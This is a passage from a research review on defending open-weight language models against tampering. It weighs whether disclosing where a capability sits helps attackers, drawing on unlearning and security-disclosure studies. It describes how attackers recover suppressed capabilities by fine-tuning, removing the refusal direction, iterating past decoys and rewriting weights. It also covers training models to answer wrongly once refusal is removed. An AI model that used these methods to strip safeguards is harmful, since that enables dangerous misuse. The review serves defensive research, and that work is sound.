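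A smaller set of weights would have made each location more precise, but neither model memorized the details well enough with 1 or 2 percent of its weights. With 5 percent, both memorized enough for the experiment, and their scores on general tests stayed close to the original models' scores. The researchers then chose three groups of people whose details would be removed and kept the other three groups to check for unwanted damage.

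Boglioni and colleagues also tested whether the masking had left visible traces. They used a simple classifier to predict from the weights which ones had been in the mask, meaning the set assigned to a group. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its picks that are correct with the share of masked weights it finds, was 0.485, compared with 0.438 for random guessing. They conclude that there is no naive way to recover the mask from the weights.

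This is encouraging for a developer who wants to keep a location secret. Planted facts spread over individual weights, unlike a block of zeros, were not easy to detect, at least for this classifier. But the result comes from only one test of one simple search.

The unlearning methods were no better at finding the place. Boglioni and colleagues measured this with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen weight inside the mask shows more sign of targeted editing than one outside it. A method that ignores the mask scores 0.5. The table gives the results for email addresses in the 1-billion-weight model. The third column shows how much of the correct answers the model still reproduced (lower is better).

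| Method | AUC | Removed addresses still reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit, which edits layers that earlier work linked to facts | 0.500 | 63.2% |
| MemFlex, which uses gradients to choose what to edit | 0.500 | 36.8% |
| SimNPO, which doesn't use a location | 0.515 | 17.7% |
| OracleGrad, which receives the true mask | 0.915 | 1.6% |

AlphaEdit and MemFlex both search for the right weights before editing, but neither located them better than chance. SimNPO removed much more of the information while hardly favoring the correct weights, so a model can stop giving an answer even if the edit mostly misses the weights where training stored the fact. OracleGrad's high AUC is expected because it could edit only the weights in the mask. More interestingly, it removed nearly all the addresses with a very simple editing technique. It also did less damage. In the 7-billion-weight model, removing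 email addresses lowered the score on a broad knowledge test by 1.5 points with OracleGrad and 28.8 points with SimNPO.

Boglioni and colleagues then tried to restore the removed details. They fine-tuned each model on details of other invented people, asked about each of 100 removed people up to 200 times, and counted how many people's details appeared at least once. Models treated with AlphaEdit or MemFlex leaked a large share of the email addresses, those treated with SimNPO leaked fewer, and those treated with OracleGrad leaked the fewest.

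The pattern varied by kind of detail. For phone and license numbers, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad did. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the larger model, and the researchers can't yet explain why. SimNPO and OracleGrad often leaked details about the same people, which suggests that some facts are hard to remove with either method.

The attack itself didn't use the mask. It changed only the last two layers, and the researchers had kept the planted facts out of those layers. Where it succeeded, it must have restored access to information still stored elsewhere in the model. This is direct evidence that an attacker can recover poorly erased facts without knowing which weights hold them, or even changing those weights.

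LACUNA therefore shows that a known location helps the defender. This conclusion should be treated with some care, because OracleGrad and SimNPO use different editing techniques. A stricter comparison would run OracleGrad's technique once with the true mask and once with a random mask of the same size. Boglioni and colleagues also caution that ordinary models may not store knowledge in such a clearly defined place. Like Proud and Fram, they suggest that developers confine sensitive material to particular weights during training.

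### The comparison these studies leave out

None of these studies compares an attacker who is told the location with one who isn't but has the same budget. Che and colleagues compared attacks on models whose developers had no exact location to disclose. Guo and colleagues, Das and Roy, and Boglioni and colleagues varied what the defender knew or where the defender edited, then attacked without using that information. Slower recovery after a well-placed edit doesn't show how much faster an attacker who knew the location would have been.

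Proud and Fram's test with vocabulary entries, the last method in their table, comes closest to an informed attack. They first reset 140 entries in the small model, which lowered its recall of the related facts to 6 percent. They then replaced exactly those entries with adapted ones from a donor model. Recall rose to 82 percent with one donor and 77 percent with another.

However, the donor entries themselves contained knowledge. When the researchers put them into a reference model trained without the names, recall rose from 3 to 60 percent. Much of the recovery may have come from the donor rather than from knowledge left in the edited model. The researchers also didn't compare the results with those of an attacker who wasn't told the location. The test depends on each name having its own vocabulary entry, which is rare in larger models. Only 1 of 307 names that Proud and Fram checked in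 a newer model family had one.

Even without a direct comparison, we can put a limit on S, the saving from being told the location, because it can't exceed what the whole recovery took. To recover half of the loss from the one-layer Perl edits, an attacker who knew the layer could have saved at most eight examples and a short training run. The limit is much higher, 92 million tokens, for the erased Wikipedia model of Shilov and colleagues, so a published location could save far more there.

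## Does publishing or standardizing the location change the attacker's costs?

Security researchers have long argued over whether publishing a system's details helps attackers more than defenders. Without a direct test, that debate is the nearest guide, but it mostly concerns software that someone can fix, so its conclusions may not hold for weights that people have already downloaded.

### Why openness might make no difference

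Anderson argues in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* that under ideal conditions openness helps attackers and defenders equally. Suppose a developer fixes each bug in a program as soon as testers find it. The testers find the easy bugs first, so the rate at which they find new ones falls to about K/t after t hours of testing, where K depends on the quality of the original code.

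Now suppose the developer keeps the source code secret, which makes every bug λ times harder to find. The t hours of testing achieve only as much as t/λ hours did before, so more bugs remain. Someone with the source code would find them at a rate of K/(t/λ), or λK/t. But secrecy slows the attacker by the same factor, so the attacker finds them at a rate of

(1/λ) × λK/t = K/t,

exactly as if the code had been open.

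Anderson's theorem assumes many independent bugs that people find at random and fix immediately. He meant it to draw attention to the ways real systems don't meet these conditions.

Released weights don't meet the last condition, because the developer can't fix copies on other people's computers. Suppose a developer who knows the location tests a model for t hours and then releases it. An attacker who doesn't know the location finds the remaining weaknesses at a rate of K/(λt). Anderson gets the same expression for software that insiders test with the source code and outsiders then test without it. The developer's advantage soon disappears for ordinary software, because outsiders do far more testing and the developer fixes what they find. Since released weights can't be fixed this way, the advantage lasts until somebody finds the location and tells others. By this argument, secrecy is more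 useful for weights than for ordinary software.

By the same formula, publishing the location before release is better than secrecy if it attracts enough outside testing. If outside reviewers increase the total testing from t to T hours, the rate falls to K/T even for an informed attacker, which is an improvement on secrecy if T is greater than λt. Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature software. With λ = 5, the reviewers would have to add more than four times the developer's own testing. This is only a rough guide, because nobody has measured λ for a location in a language model, and the formula assumes a large number of independent bugs rather than one capability in one place.

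### When secrecy works

Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, uses the example of a pit covered with leaves, which may well catch the first intruder but is useless once intruders know where it is. Secrecy therefore works best when attackers get only one attempt, learn little from it and don't share what they learn. It also makes more sense when disclosure wouldn't lead to a better defense.

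The table applies these conditions to a closed model and to one that anyone can download.

| Secrecy works better if | Closed model | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers get few attempts | The company can limit attempts and close accounts | Attackers can make unlimited attempts in private |
| Attackers learn little from each attempt | They see only the answers | They see every weight and all internal activity |
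| Attackers don't share what they learn | They may share it, but the company can change the model | They may share it, and the file stays the same |
| Disclosure wouldn't improve the defense | The company can repair the model | Only later models can improve |

Downloadable weights meet only the last condition. Secrecy does little to protect them, but publishing a weakness after release doesn't protect the released model either.

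One example in Swire's account was a program that freezes permanently when someone tampers with it. Aitel (2004) replied in *Re: Security & Obscurity*, a post to the Full Disclosure mailing list, that people who hold a program can always return it to an earlier state and try again, so they never need a second copy. Swire had answered that some attackers lack continuous access, for instance when the program runs on someone else's system. Both points are right, and they describe the two columns of the table. A trap that damages the model when someone tampers with it would not stop an attacker who kept a copy of the original file.

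Keeping the location secret might still help against some attackers. People who steal a closed model's weights may not share what they learn. Security experts also told Swire that knowledge of attacks often spreads surprisingly slowly. Many attackers follow a script and give up when one step fails. But once someone shares a restored model, others can use it without carrying out the attack themselves.

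Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, sorted cases by how much disclosure helps each side. Disclosing military secrets mostly helps attackers, while supporters of open-source software assume that disclosing code mostly helps defenders. The effect of disclosing a suppressed capability's location depends on how the developer suppressed it. If an unlearned capability is hard to find but easy to restore, its location is more like a military secret. If the developer deleted the module, publishing its location may do little for attackers but help outsiders look for anything left elsewhere. Publishing the location of a gated module with an obvious switch may help neither side, because everyone can already find it.

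### Publication and standardization are different decisions

*Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends, 2004) points out that Swire's model rates its factors as high or low, without numbers. A simple example with invented numbers shows why it matters whether a location is published, standardized or both.

Suppose there are ten models. Finding the capability in a model costs an attacker 20 units, and restoring it then costs 5. If each model has a different secret place, an attacker who wants all ten pays

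10 × (20 + 5) = 250.

If all ten share one secret place, the attacker has to find it only once, for a total of 20 + 10 × 5 = 70. If the developers publish the places, the total is 10 × 5 = 50, whether or not the places are the same.

| Cost of restoring all ten models | Different secret places | One shared secret place | Published places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring requires the location | 250 | 70 | 50 |
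| Restoring doesn't require the location | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| The capability was deleted, and relearning costs 500 per model | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

In the first row, standardizing the location saves the attacker 180 units even if it remains secret. Publishing it then saves only another 20. Developers who agree on one location could therefore lose most of the protection without ever publishing it.

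The order reverses for an attacker who needs to restore only one model, and publication matters more than standardization. Restoring the model takes 25 units of effort if the location is secret, whether or not other models share it, and 5 if the location is public. Standardization helps this attacker only if someone else has already found the shared location. One restored model may be enough for many purposes, but standardization matters more when better models keep appearing and attackers want to restore each new one.

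The second row is closer to the experiments on post-hoc unlearning, in which attackers restored capabilities without knowing where in the model they were. Those attackers had no reason to search, so publishing the location would have saved them no searching. In the third row, even an attacker who searched every model unnecessarily would have a total of 5,200 instead of 5,000, so disclosure would save less than 4 percent. This assumes that knowing the old location doesn't make relearning easier.

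A shared secret is also harder to keep. Suppose ten developers each have a 5 percent chance of leaking the location of the capability in their own model. If the places differ, the average loss is half a place, and a leak exposes only one model. If all ten share a place, the chance that at least one developer leaks it is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 percent,

and any leak exposes all ten models. The average number of exposed models rises from 0.5 to 4.

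The example also assumes that finding the location in one model reveals it in the next. This would be nearly true under a standard that fixed the exact layers and units, but an attacker would still have to do some searching if the standard described only the form of the module. If each search after the first took 2 units of effort instead of 20, the total for ten models would be 20 + 9 × 2 + 50 = 88, still much closer to 70 than to 250.

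### The IEEE 1735 break

IEEE 1735, a standard for protecting chip designs, shows how a shared weakness can affect a whole industry. Modern chips combine ready-made blocks from many companies, which don't want customers to copy or alter their designs. The standard describes how to encrypt these blocks so that a customer's design software can use them without revealing their contents to the customer.

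The designer encrypts the block with a fresh key, then encrypts that key separately for each brand of design software allowed to open the block. Each brand's private key is hidden in the software on the customer's computer, so the customer is a white-box attacker. Most blocks work with several brands, and an attacker who extracts one brand's private key can open every block that supports that brand.

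Chhotaray, Nahiyan and colleagues (2017), in *Standardizing Bad Cryptographic Practice*, found serious mistakes in the cryptography of the IEEE P1735 standard itself. They could recover entire designs and insert malicious circuits, and the obvious quick fixes didn't stop all their attacks. CERT Coordination Center's *IEEE P1735 implementations may have weak cryptographic protections* (2017) lists seven weaknesses in the standard and describes it as "vague/silent on security critical decisions".

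Speith, Schweins and colleagues (2021) showed in *How Not to Protect Your IP* that better cryptography wouldn't solve the problem, because attackers could take the private keys from the design software. They analyzed products from six major vendors and recovered all 13 private keys in them.

| Software | Main protection for the private keys | Keys recovered | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Quartus Prime | None of note | 1 | 1 hour |
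| Cadence Xcelium | None of note | 2 | 1 hour |
| Lattice Radiant | None of note | 1 | 3 hours |
| Siemens ModelSim | White-box cryptography | 3 | 3 days |
| Microsemi Libero SoC | Obfuscated code, debugger detection and a key split into parts | 1 | 1 week |
| Xilinx Vivado | Obfuscated code, debugger detection and white-box cryptography | 5 | 2 weeks |

The standard is partly to blame. It relied on a secret inside software that the customer controlled, recommended one key for all copies of a product, and allowed vendors to build the key into the program. It treated extracting a key by tampering with the software as an implementation issue, and gave vendors no guidance on how to prevent it.

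The vendors were responsible for how well they protected their keys. Three did almost nothing, which the standard allowed. The others used protections that specialists could defeat in days or weeks. Speith and colleagues also found that Xilinx's white-box scheme was the same as the one in Google's Widevine video protection, probably because both came from one supplier. The standard didn't require that scheme, so companies can share a weakness without agreeing to use the same scheme.

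Better implementations would only have delayed the attackers, because the software has to decrypt a block before working on it, and an attacker can then read the decrypted block from memory. Even if the software ran in protected hardware, the finished chip design would still contain the block's circuitry.

Public information made the search easier. In several products, the researchers used key names from the vendors' documentation to find the relevant code. Secrecy about the code had some value, since they concluded that strong obfuscation was the only protection that significantly slowed them down. Even so, the small team needed only about two weeks to recover the best-protected keys. The products differed in many ways, so the gap between one hour and two weeks doesn't measure how much time secrecy added.

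IEEE has since replaced the 2014 edition (IEEE, 2023) and is working on another revision. Vendors can also issue new keys. Neither step protects an old encrypted file from someone who has both the file and the old key.

### Would variety be safer?

In 2003, Dan Geer and six other security specialists argued in *CyberInsecurity* that the world depended too heavily on Microsoft Windows, because one attack could work on most computers. They called this a monoculture, after the farming practice of growing a single crop, which one disease can destroy. Swire had already suggested shipping standard software in "five or fifty or five million separate versions", each slightly different, so that an attack on one might not work on another.

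Some evidence suggests that variety helps. In 2011, Miguel Garcia and colleagues examined about 15 years of published flaws in 11 operating systems and found that several combinations of systems shared few flaws. An attacker who broke into one of these systems would often have needed a different flaw to break into another.

But systems developed separately can still share weaknesses. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs each. Students had written the versions independently from the same specification. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent, probably because some parts of the problem were difficult for everyone. Language models trained on similar data with similar methods could also share weaknesses, even if each developer chose a different location for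 the capability.

Software developers have also tried to hide the location of a program's contents by making it different in each copy. Many operating systems load a program's code at a random place in memory, so an attacker can't rely on a fixed address. In 2004, Hovav Shacham and colleagues tested this defense on a web server with 32-bit addresses. Their attack took 216 seconds on average, because there were only about 65,000 possible places and the server let them keep guessing. Modern 64-bit systems have many more possible places, but an attacker with a model's weights can keep guessing, as Shacham's team did.

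Variety also has drawbacks for defenders. Swire warned that randomized software might interact with other programs in unpredictable ways. For AI models, outsiders might need a different inspection tool for each design, and each design would get less scrutiny. Variety could even help an attacker who needs only one model. Suppose finding the location takes 20 units of effort on average across ten designs but only 2 in the weakest, and the rest of the attack takes 5 more. The attacker would choose the weakest model and spend 7 units in total, instead of 25 for a standard design of average strength.

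A common standard is therefore a reasonable choice if it makes every model as well protected as the best design anyone could have produced separately. IEEE 1735 did not meet this condition because its shared rules allowed vendors to leave their keys unprotected. A standard that requires developers to delete the capability before release would be less risky than one that requires a switch in a fixed place, because knowing the location would help an attacker much less.

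### Disclosure or the weakness itself?

Publishing a weakness can make attacks more common. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compared software flaws disclosed in full with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. After full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more of the potential targets, and the risk of a first attack was higher. People don't choose at random which flaws to publish in full, so some of the difference could come from the flaws themselves, but the study is still evidence that disclosure matters.

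Anderson describes an argument by Eric Rescorla that is even less favorable to publishing. If a program has very many unrelated flaws, fixing one barely makes it safer, but publishing it makes every unrepaired copy easy to attack. A downloaded model resembles an unrepaired copy, although later models can benefit from what researchers learn.

The processors that banks used to protect cash-machine PINs show why it is difficult to separate the effect of publication from the effect of a weak design. According to Anderson, the technology was about 20 years old and its design was relatively obscure when researchers published the first attacks in late 2000. Others soon found many more, and the protection became largely ineffective. Publication clearly drew attention to the processors, but the attacks worked because the designs were already weak. The long period without published attacks had given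 banks false confidence in them.

A more recent example is the simple internal feature behind refusal. Researchers found a similar one in many chat models, and removing it became routine after they published the finding. Ordinary training, rather than any standard, had produced this shared weakness, and people learned from the publication what kind of feature to look for.

How much the publication saved attackers depends on what else they could have done. Let F be the cost of finding the feature, R the cost of using it, and A the cost of the cheapest attack that ignores it. If A is at least R, the saving is

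S = min(F + R, A) − R.

With the earlier numbers, F = 20 and R = 5, publication saves the attacker 20 units if there is no easier method. If another attack takes 8 units, publication saves only 3. Refusal seems closer to the second case, since ordinary fine-tuning also broke it in Proud and Fram's tests.

The weakness therefore made the attack possible, and publication probably made it easier and more widespread. Nobody can say how much of the spread publication caused, because there is no comparable group of models for which the finding stayed secret. The finding would also have been hard to keep secret, because the feature was present in models from many developers and anyone who downloaded one could have discovered it independently.

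## Which defenses still work when the attacker knows the location?

A developer who follows Kerckhoffs's principle assumes that attackers know how a defense works and where the capability is or used to be. The defense then depends on keeping something else from the attackers, and what that is varies a great deal between defenses.

| Defense | What the developer has to keep from attackers |
|---|---|
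| Filtering the training data | Nothing in the model, although the removed documents would help an attacker |
| Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one | The original model |
| Training against tampering | Nothing |
| Decoys | The original model, and possibly the places of the decoys |
| Storing the module separately | The module's file |
| Encrypting the module | The key and every decrypted copy |
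| Running the module in protected hardware | The keys inside the chip |

A defense that depends on few secrets isn't necessarily strong. Training a model to resist tampering doesn't depend on keeping anything secret, but in later tests it mostly either had little effect or badly damaged the model.

### Never learning the capability

Data filtering leaves no location to disclose. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, and tried to filter out biology that could help someone build a weapon. Their stronger filter dropped every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed 8.4 percent of the documents in the main stage of training. In the final stage, they used a milder version, in which a small classifier restored harmless documents that the blocklist had caught. Filtering took less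 than 1 percent as much computing power as training, and the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of other knowledge.

The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, but they didn't trust its raw scores, because always picking the longest answer gets 46 percent right. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, they scored each answer separately instead of showing the model all four.

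They then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats. This took about 10,000 steps, or 17 hours on two high-end GPUs. The filtered models resisted attacks of this size, while safeguards added after training failed against attacks less than a tenth as long. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't raise the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, one of the safeguards added after training, which Che and colleagues tested under the name representation rerouting.

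O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but held back the documents they had filtered out. Those documents are the closest thing this defense has to a key, because an attacker needs similar material to teach the model the topic. The researchers think getting good data may be a bigger obstacle than running extra training steps, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. But it isn't well understood how much less effective an attack becomes with cheaper data.

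Filtering doesn't help when the attacker supplies the information in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given each paper's abstract with the question. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the abstracts, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied abstracts. The researchers note that someone who can find the information with a search tool could also read it without the model's help. A capable model might still help that person apply it.

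These models were also weak for their size. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50 percent on WMDP-Bio, and they tested the models only with multiple-choice questions about proxy knowledge. Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behavior. In other groups' experiments, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers than models trained on it.

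### Does removing information guarantee slow recovery?

Filtering appears to work because the dangerous information isn't there, so a developer might want to treat the absence of information as proof of resistance. Rosati and colleagues argue that it can't serve as proof. They measure information by mutual information, which for any two quantities A and B is

I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B).

H(A) is the uncertainty about A, and H(A | B) is the uncertainty that remains once B is known. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. A reliable report of the toss removes all of it, so the mutual information between toss and report is one bit. Knowing today's weather removes none of it, so the mutual information between weather and toss is zero.

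Perfect filtering brings the mutual information between the harmful dataset and the finished weights to zero, because the weights would have been the same whatever the harmful documents contained. But this describes the weights at release, while an attack depends on how quickly they change during further training.

Rosati and colleagues show the gap with a model that has a single weight, θ, and always predicts θ. It starts at 0 and trains on T examples. One is harmful and has the label Y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The rest are safe and have the label 0. Each update moves θ a fraction η of the way toward the label. If the harmful example comes at position i, counting from 0, the final weight is

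θ = η(1 − η)^(T − i − 1) Y.

The sign of θ always reveals Y, so the mutual information is one bit wherever the harmful example comes, but the recovery time depends on its position. Suppose T is 4 and η is 0.5. The weight ends at 0.5 or −0.5 if the harmful example came last, and at 0.0625 or −0.0625 if it came first. An attacker then trains on the harmful example, and each step moves the weight a tenth of the remaining distance toward Y. Reducing the error, ½(θ − Y)², to 0.01 takes 12 steps if the example came last and 18 if it came first.

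The later safe examples hide the harmful one without removing any information about it. Rosati and colleagues saw a similar trend in a language model with 160 million weights, which tended to recover a task faster if it had been trained on that task later. They didn't measure mutual information in that model.

Rosati and colleagues' more serious challenge concerns the weights. Two sets of weights can give the same outputs for every input, but a model may learn much faster with one set than with the other. Rosati and colleagues rewrote the weights of the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance* without changing the models' outputs. They then fine-tuned each version on WMDP-Bio for 293 updates and averaged three runs.

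| Model | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn quickly | 69.3% | 54.0% |

The rewriting erased all of filtering's advantage on the training questions and more than half of it on new questions. The remaining six-point gap is about as large as the variation between runs. The unfiltered model could also be made to look as resistant as the filtered one, although it had been trained on all the dangerous material.

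Rosati and colleagues' experiment does not fully support their suggestion that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance once testers allow for this. The original attack used about 34 times as many steps as theirs and trained on scientific text. Practice on multiple-choice questions may partly teach a model how to answer such questions, as O'Brien and colleagues suspected of one of their own attacks. Rosati and colleagues limit their conclusion to these runs and this budget, and say that filtering can still be useful. O'Brien and colleagues warned in 2025 that other attacks would probably draw more capability from their models than their own attacks had.

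The challenge does change how developers should test, because rewriting the file took few resources and no training data, and developers have to assume that attackers can do it. Any recovery time they promise has to hold for the equivalent version of the file in which the capability returns fastest. Rewriting also sped up recovery in a very small model that had been made to unlearn a task, from 280 steps to 25 in a single run. Tests found selective gradient masking and GRAM about as hard to undo as filtering, but those tests would also need to include rewritten files.

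### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

A developer who has already trained a model on unfiltered data would have to retrain it from scratch to use filtering. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested an alternative that uses distillation, which trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers already use distillation to make smaller and cheaper models.

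Lee and colleagues trained one model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English one until their outputs were almost the same, even on Korean text. This looked like perfect unlearning, but the bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the English model learned it. A third model, which started from random weights and was also trained to imitate the English model, took about as long to learn Korean as the English model did. Matching the English model's outputs was therefore not enough to make the bilingual model resist retraining, because its old weights still made Korean easy to relearn.

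In practice no ideal teacher exists, so the researchers used models that had gone through ordinary unlearning as teachers. They tried three unlearning methods, including RMU, to remove either Korean or multiplication and division. The students were always harder to retrain than their teachers, and some were nearly as hard to retrain as models trained on filtered data. The weakest result came from RMU on arithmetic. That teacher had kept only 62 percent accuracy in addition and subtraction, compared with 80 percent for the best method, so the student had a poor model to imitate.

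Training a student from scratch is expensive. Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it by distillation. The repair starts from the weights

θ_start = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN,

where N is random noise, β sets its strength, and α sets how much of the old model to replace. A larger α made the capability harder to restore but the repair more expensive. At the strongest setting, the result was as robust as filtering for 60 to 80 percent of the computing power. It also required labels for only 0.01 percent of the training data, whereas filtering has to sort all of it.

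The results were weaker on Gemma-2-2B, an existing model with about two billion weights. The method slowed the recovery of dangerous knowledge but lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by 4.88 percent, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers think they did too little repair training, since it used only 0.015 percent as much text as the model's original training.

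A fully distilled student has no old location to attack, because its weights started out random. The developer can publish the whole method but has to withhold the original model, which still has the capability. This defense therefore works only if the original hasn't already been released.

### Training against tampering

Another approach leaves the capability suppressed and tries to make the weights themselves hard to retrain. The best-known example is TAR, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) presented in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates a short fine-tuning attack, looks at the model the attack would produce, and adjusts the starting weights to make that outcome worse for the attacker. In simplified form, training minimizes

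λ₁ × (average attacker success after a simulated attack) + λ₂ × (loss of ordinary abilities),

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two aims.

How the developer measured the attacker's success affected how well the defense worked. An earlier method tried to maximize the attacked model's error. The model learned to produce a huge error in the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker then recovered quickly. Tamirisa and colleagues instead trained the attacked model to be as uncertain as possible about the next word, which eventually held back the simulated attacker at every step.

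The first results for TAR were encouraging. After 26 fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model averaged 35.2 percent on biosecurity questions, compared with 64.9 percent for RMU and 70.5 percent for a model with no defense. The researchers also reported that TAR lowered accuracy on other subjects from 67.3 to 54.7 percent before any attack.

Later tests were less favorable. Che and colleagues had found that the TAR model resisted most attacks but often didn't write fluent text. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it was expensive and delicate to train. *TamperBench* tested a published TAR model that its developers had trained to keep refusing harmful requests. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful the answers were, TAR lowered the worst result by 0.12. But the model scored about 18 percent on a difficult general test, compared with 45 percent for the undefended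 model. Failure to follow the answer format caused 8 points of that drop, and wrong answers caused the rest. When the *TamperBench* researchers applied TAR themselves, it lowered the average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on two others.

None of this involved a leaked secret. TAR's protection depends on real attacks resembling the simulated ones, and the developer can't control what attackers do.

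*TamperBench* found the same weakness in all 21 open-weight models it tested, which had up to 8 billion weights and included five with added defenses. It used nine kinds of tampering, two of which were ordinary fine-tuning with no harmful intent. It tried 40 versions of each attack on each model and kept the most harmful result that reduced the model's general ability by no more than 10 percent. Every model reached at least 0.74 on the harmfulness scale. A smaller trial found the same problem in a larger model, with 70 billion weights, which reached 0.93.

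The researchers also applied seven defenses to each of three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. A weak test can make a defense look effective. A defense called Booster reduced one model's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 against an attack with at most 64 training steps and only 2 percent harmful examples. But against the full-strength attack, Booster and a version of TAR left harmfulness at 0.82 or higher, even after careful tuning.

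These tests measured whether a model still refuses, so they provide little evidence about filtering. A filtered model that no longer refuses may still lack the knowledge to answer correctly.

### Decoys that hide where refusal is

Decoys depend on keeping attackers from finding the right location. Attackers estimate the internal direction behind refusal by comparing the model's activity on harmful and harmless requests. *Decoy Direction Optimization* describes a way to spoil that comparison. The developer takes over a few hidden units that contribute little to the model and makes them produce a strong signal, at right angles to the refusal direction, whenever a harmful request arrives. An attacker who makes the comparison then finds and removes the decoy, and the real refusal mechanism keeps working.

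The researchers proved a limit on how close the attacker's estimate can get. Let d be the strength of the decoy signal, s the strength of everything else in the comparison, and r the part of s that really concerns refusal. If d is greater than s, and the attacker removes a single direction, then

overlap ≤ r / (d − s),

where an overlap of 0 means that the attacker misses refusal completely and 1 means a direct hit. With r = 1, s = 2 and d = 12, the overlap is at most 0.1. The limit applies to one fixed estimate and not to an attacker who keeps estimating again after each removal.

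On a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the standard attack succeeded on 85 percent of harmful requests without decoys and 1.8 percent with them. With decoys, it succeeded on fewer than 10 percent in all six model families in the main tests. A single run to add the decoys took about two minutes on one GPU. When the attacker repeated the estimate up to eight times, the attack's success rate rose to 65 percent, compared with 58 percent against the best of the defenses that required more computation. More decoys help against attackers who remove many directions, but each decoy is weaker because the developer has to divide the signal among them.

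*Decoy Direction Optimization* partly follows Kerckhoffs's principle. It assumes the attacker knows about the decoys and can read all the weights, but doesn't have the original model and doesn't fine-tune. These limits matter because fine-tuning is a common attack, and anyone with both versions of a model can compare them. The paper suggests that model-hosting websites could add decoys to other developers' releases, but the original versions are often already public.

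The location of the decoys may be a third secret. In one set of tests, the attacker searched for the altered units and tried to switch them off. This undid part of the defense, but attacks still succeeded less often than on a model without decoys. The search was hard because it relied on the attacker's own estimate of the refusal direction, which the decoys had made inaccurate. These tests don't show how much protection would remain if the developer published a list of the altered units. The decoys' location might therefore work like a key, which is acceptable under Kerckhoffs's principle only if the developer can keep it secret and change it.

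Proud and Fram tested the same defense on a different model, which they had trained to refuse questions about film directors. They fitted the decoys 12 times, and five of the resulting models passed their checks. Before the attack, these five refused 98.6 to 100 percent of the test questions. Without fine-tuning the models, they then searched for the most effective directions to remove, and refusal fell to 0 to 3.1 percent in all five.

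After the attack, the models still produced the right director less often than models without decoys, for at most 46.4 percent of test questions compared with at least 56.5 percent. Yet when Proud and Fram gave the attacked models four names to choose from, the models ranked the right one first at least 94 percent of the time. The two measurements used different questions. The attack aimed only to stop the refusals, so one aimed at recovering the answers might have done better. It is unclear whether accuracy was lower because the decoys were still protecting the answers or because the attack had damaged the model.

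### Wrong answers after an attack

Another kind of deception is designed for attackers who succeed in removing refusal. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) trained models to behave normally until refusal is removed, and then to give fluent answers with a critical mistake. An attacker can't tell which answers are wrong without checking them, and acting on a wrong one could waste a lot of time and money.

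An experiment with a harmless marker phrase showed that training can tie a behavior to an attack in this way. Russinovich simulated the removal of a model's refusals during training and trained the model to produce the phrase under that condition. The phrase appeared in 0.55 percent of the intact model's responses and 99.98 percent of its responses after a real attack. With ordinary training, the phrase appeared in 78.31 percent of responses before the attack and 0.14 percent afterward.

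The full defense met its targets on seven of eight models. After an attack, a judging model found a fatal flaw in 51 to 90 percent of those seven models' answers to hazardous requests. That was 27 to 84 percentage points more than in undefended models. But attackers can ask the same question many times. On one model, combining 64 answers produced a fully usable procedure for 8.3 percent of the test requests. An attacker who could check every detail would have found such a procedure for 41.7 percent. Some of the other models leaked considerably more.

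Russinovich states that a public copy of the original model defeats the defense, so the defense depends on keeping the original secret. The method also leaves the correct knowledge in the weights, and Russinovich doesn't claim protection against attackers who retrain the model on verified information. Wrong answers can also be unsafe, since a mistaken procedure could still hurt someone. O'Brien and colleagues had less success with false information. They mixed incorrect biology documents into training and found no convincing improvement over filtering alone, though they had the different aim of keeping the model from ever learning the facts.

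### Keeping the module out of the released file

A developer who wants to keep the capability for some users can store it separately. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability*, using models that recognize the same person or vehicle in images from different cameras. Their method, MoME, divides the model into a core and a removable part. In every round of training, the core learns only from images of people whose data the developer may keep. The removable part then learns from everyone's images while the core stays fixed. The developer can release the core and keep the removable part in a private file.

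In one test, Chen and colleagues removed half of the 751 people in a training set and kept only four images of each of the others. They then ran three attacks for detecting whether an image was in the training data. The attacks revealed about as much from the core as from a model trained from scratch without the removed people. The core also matched images better than that model did, and adding the private part restored the accuracy of a model trained on all the data.

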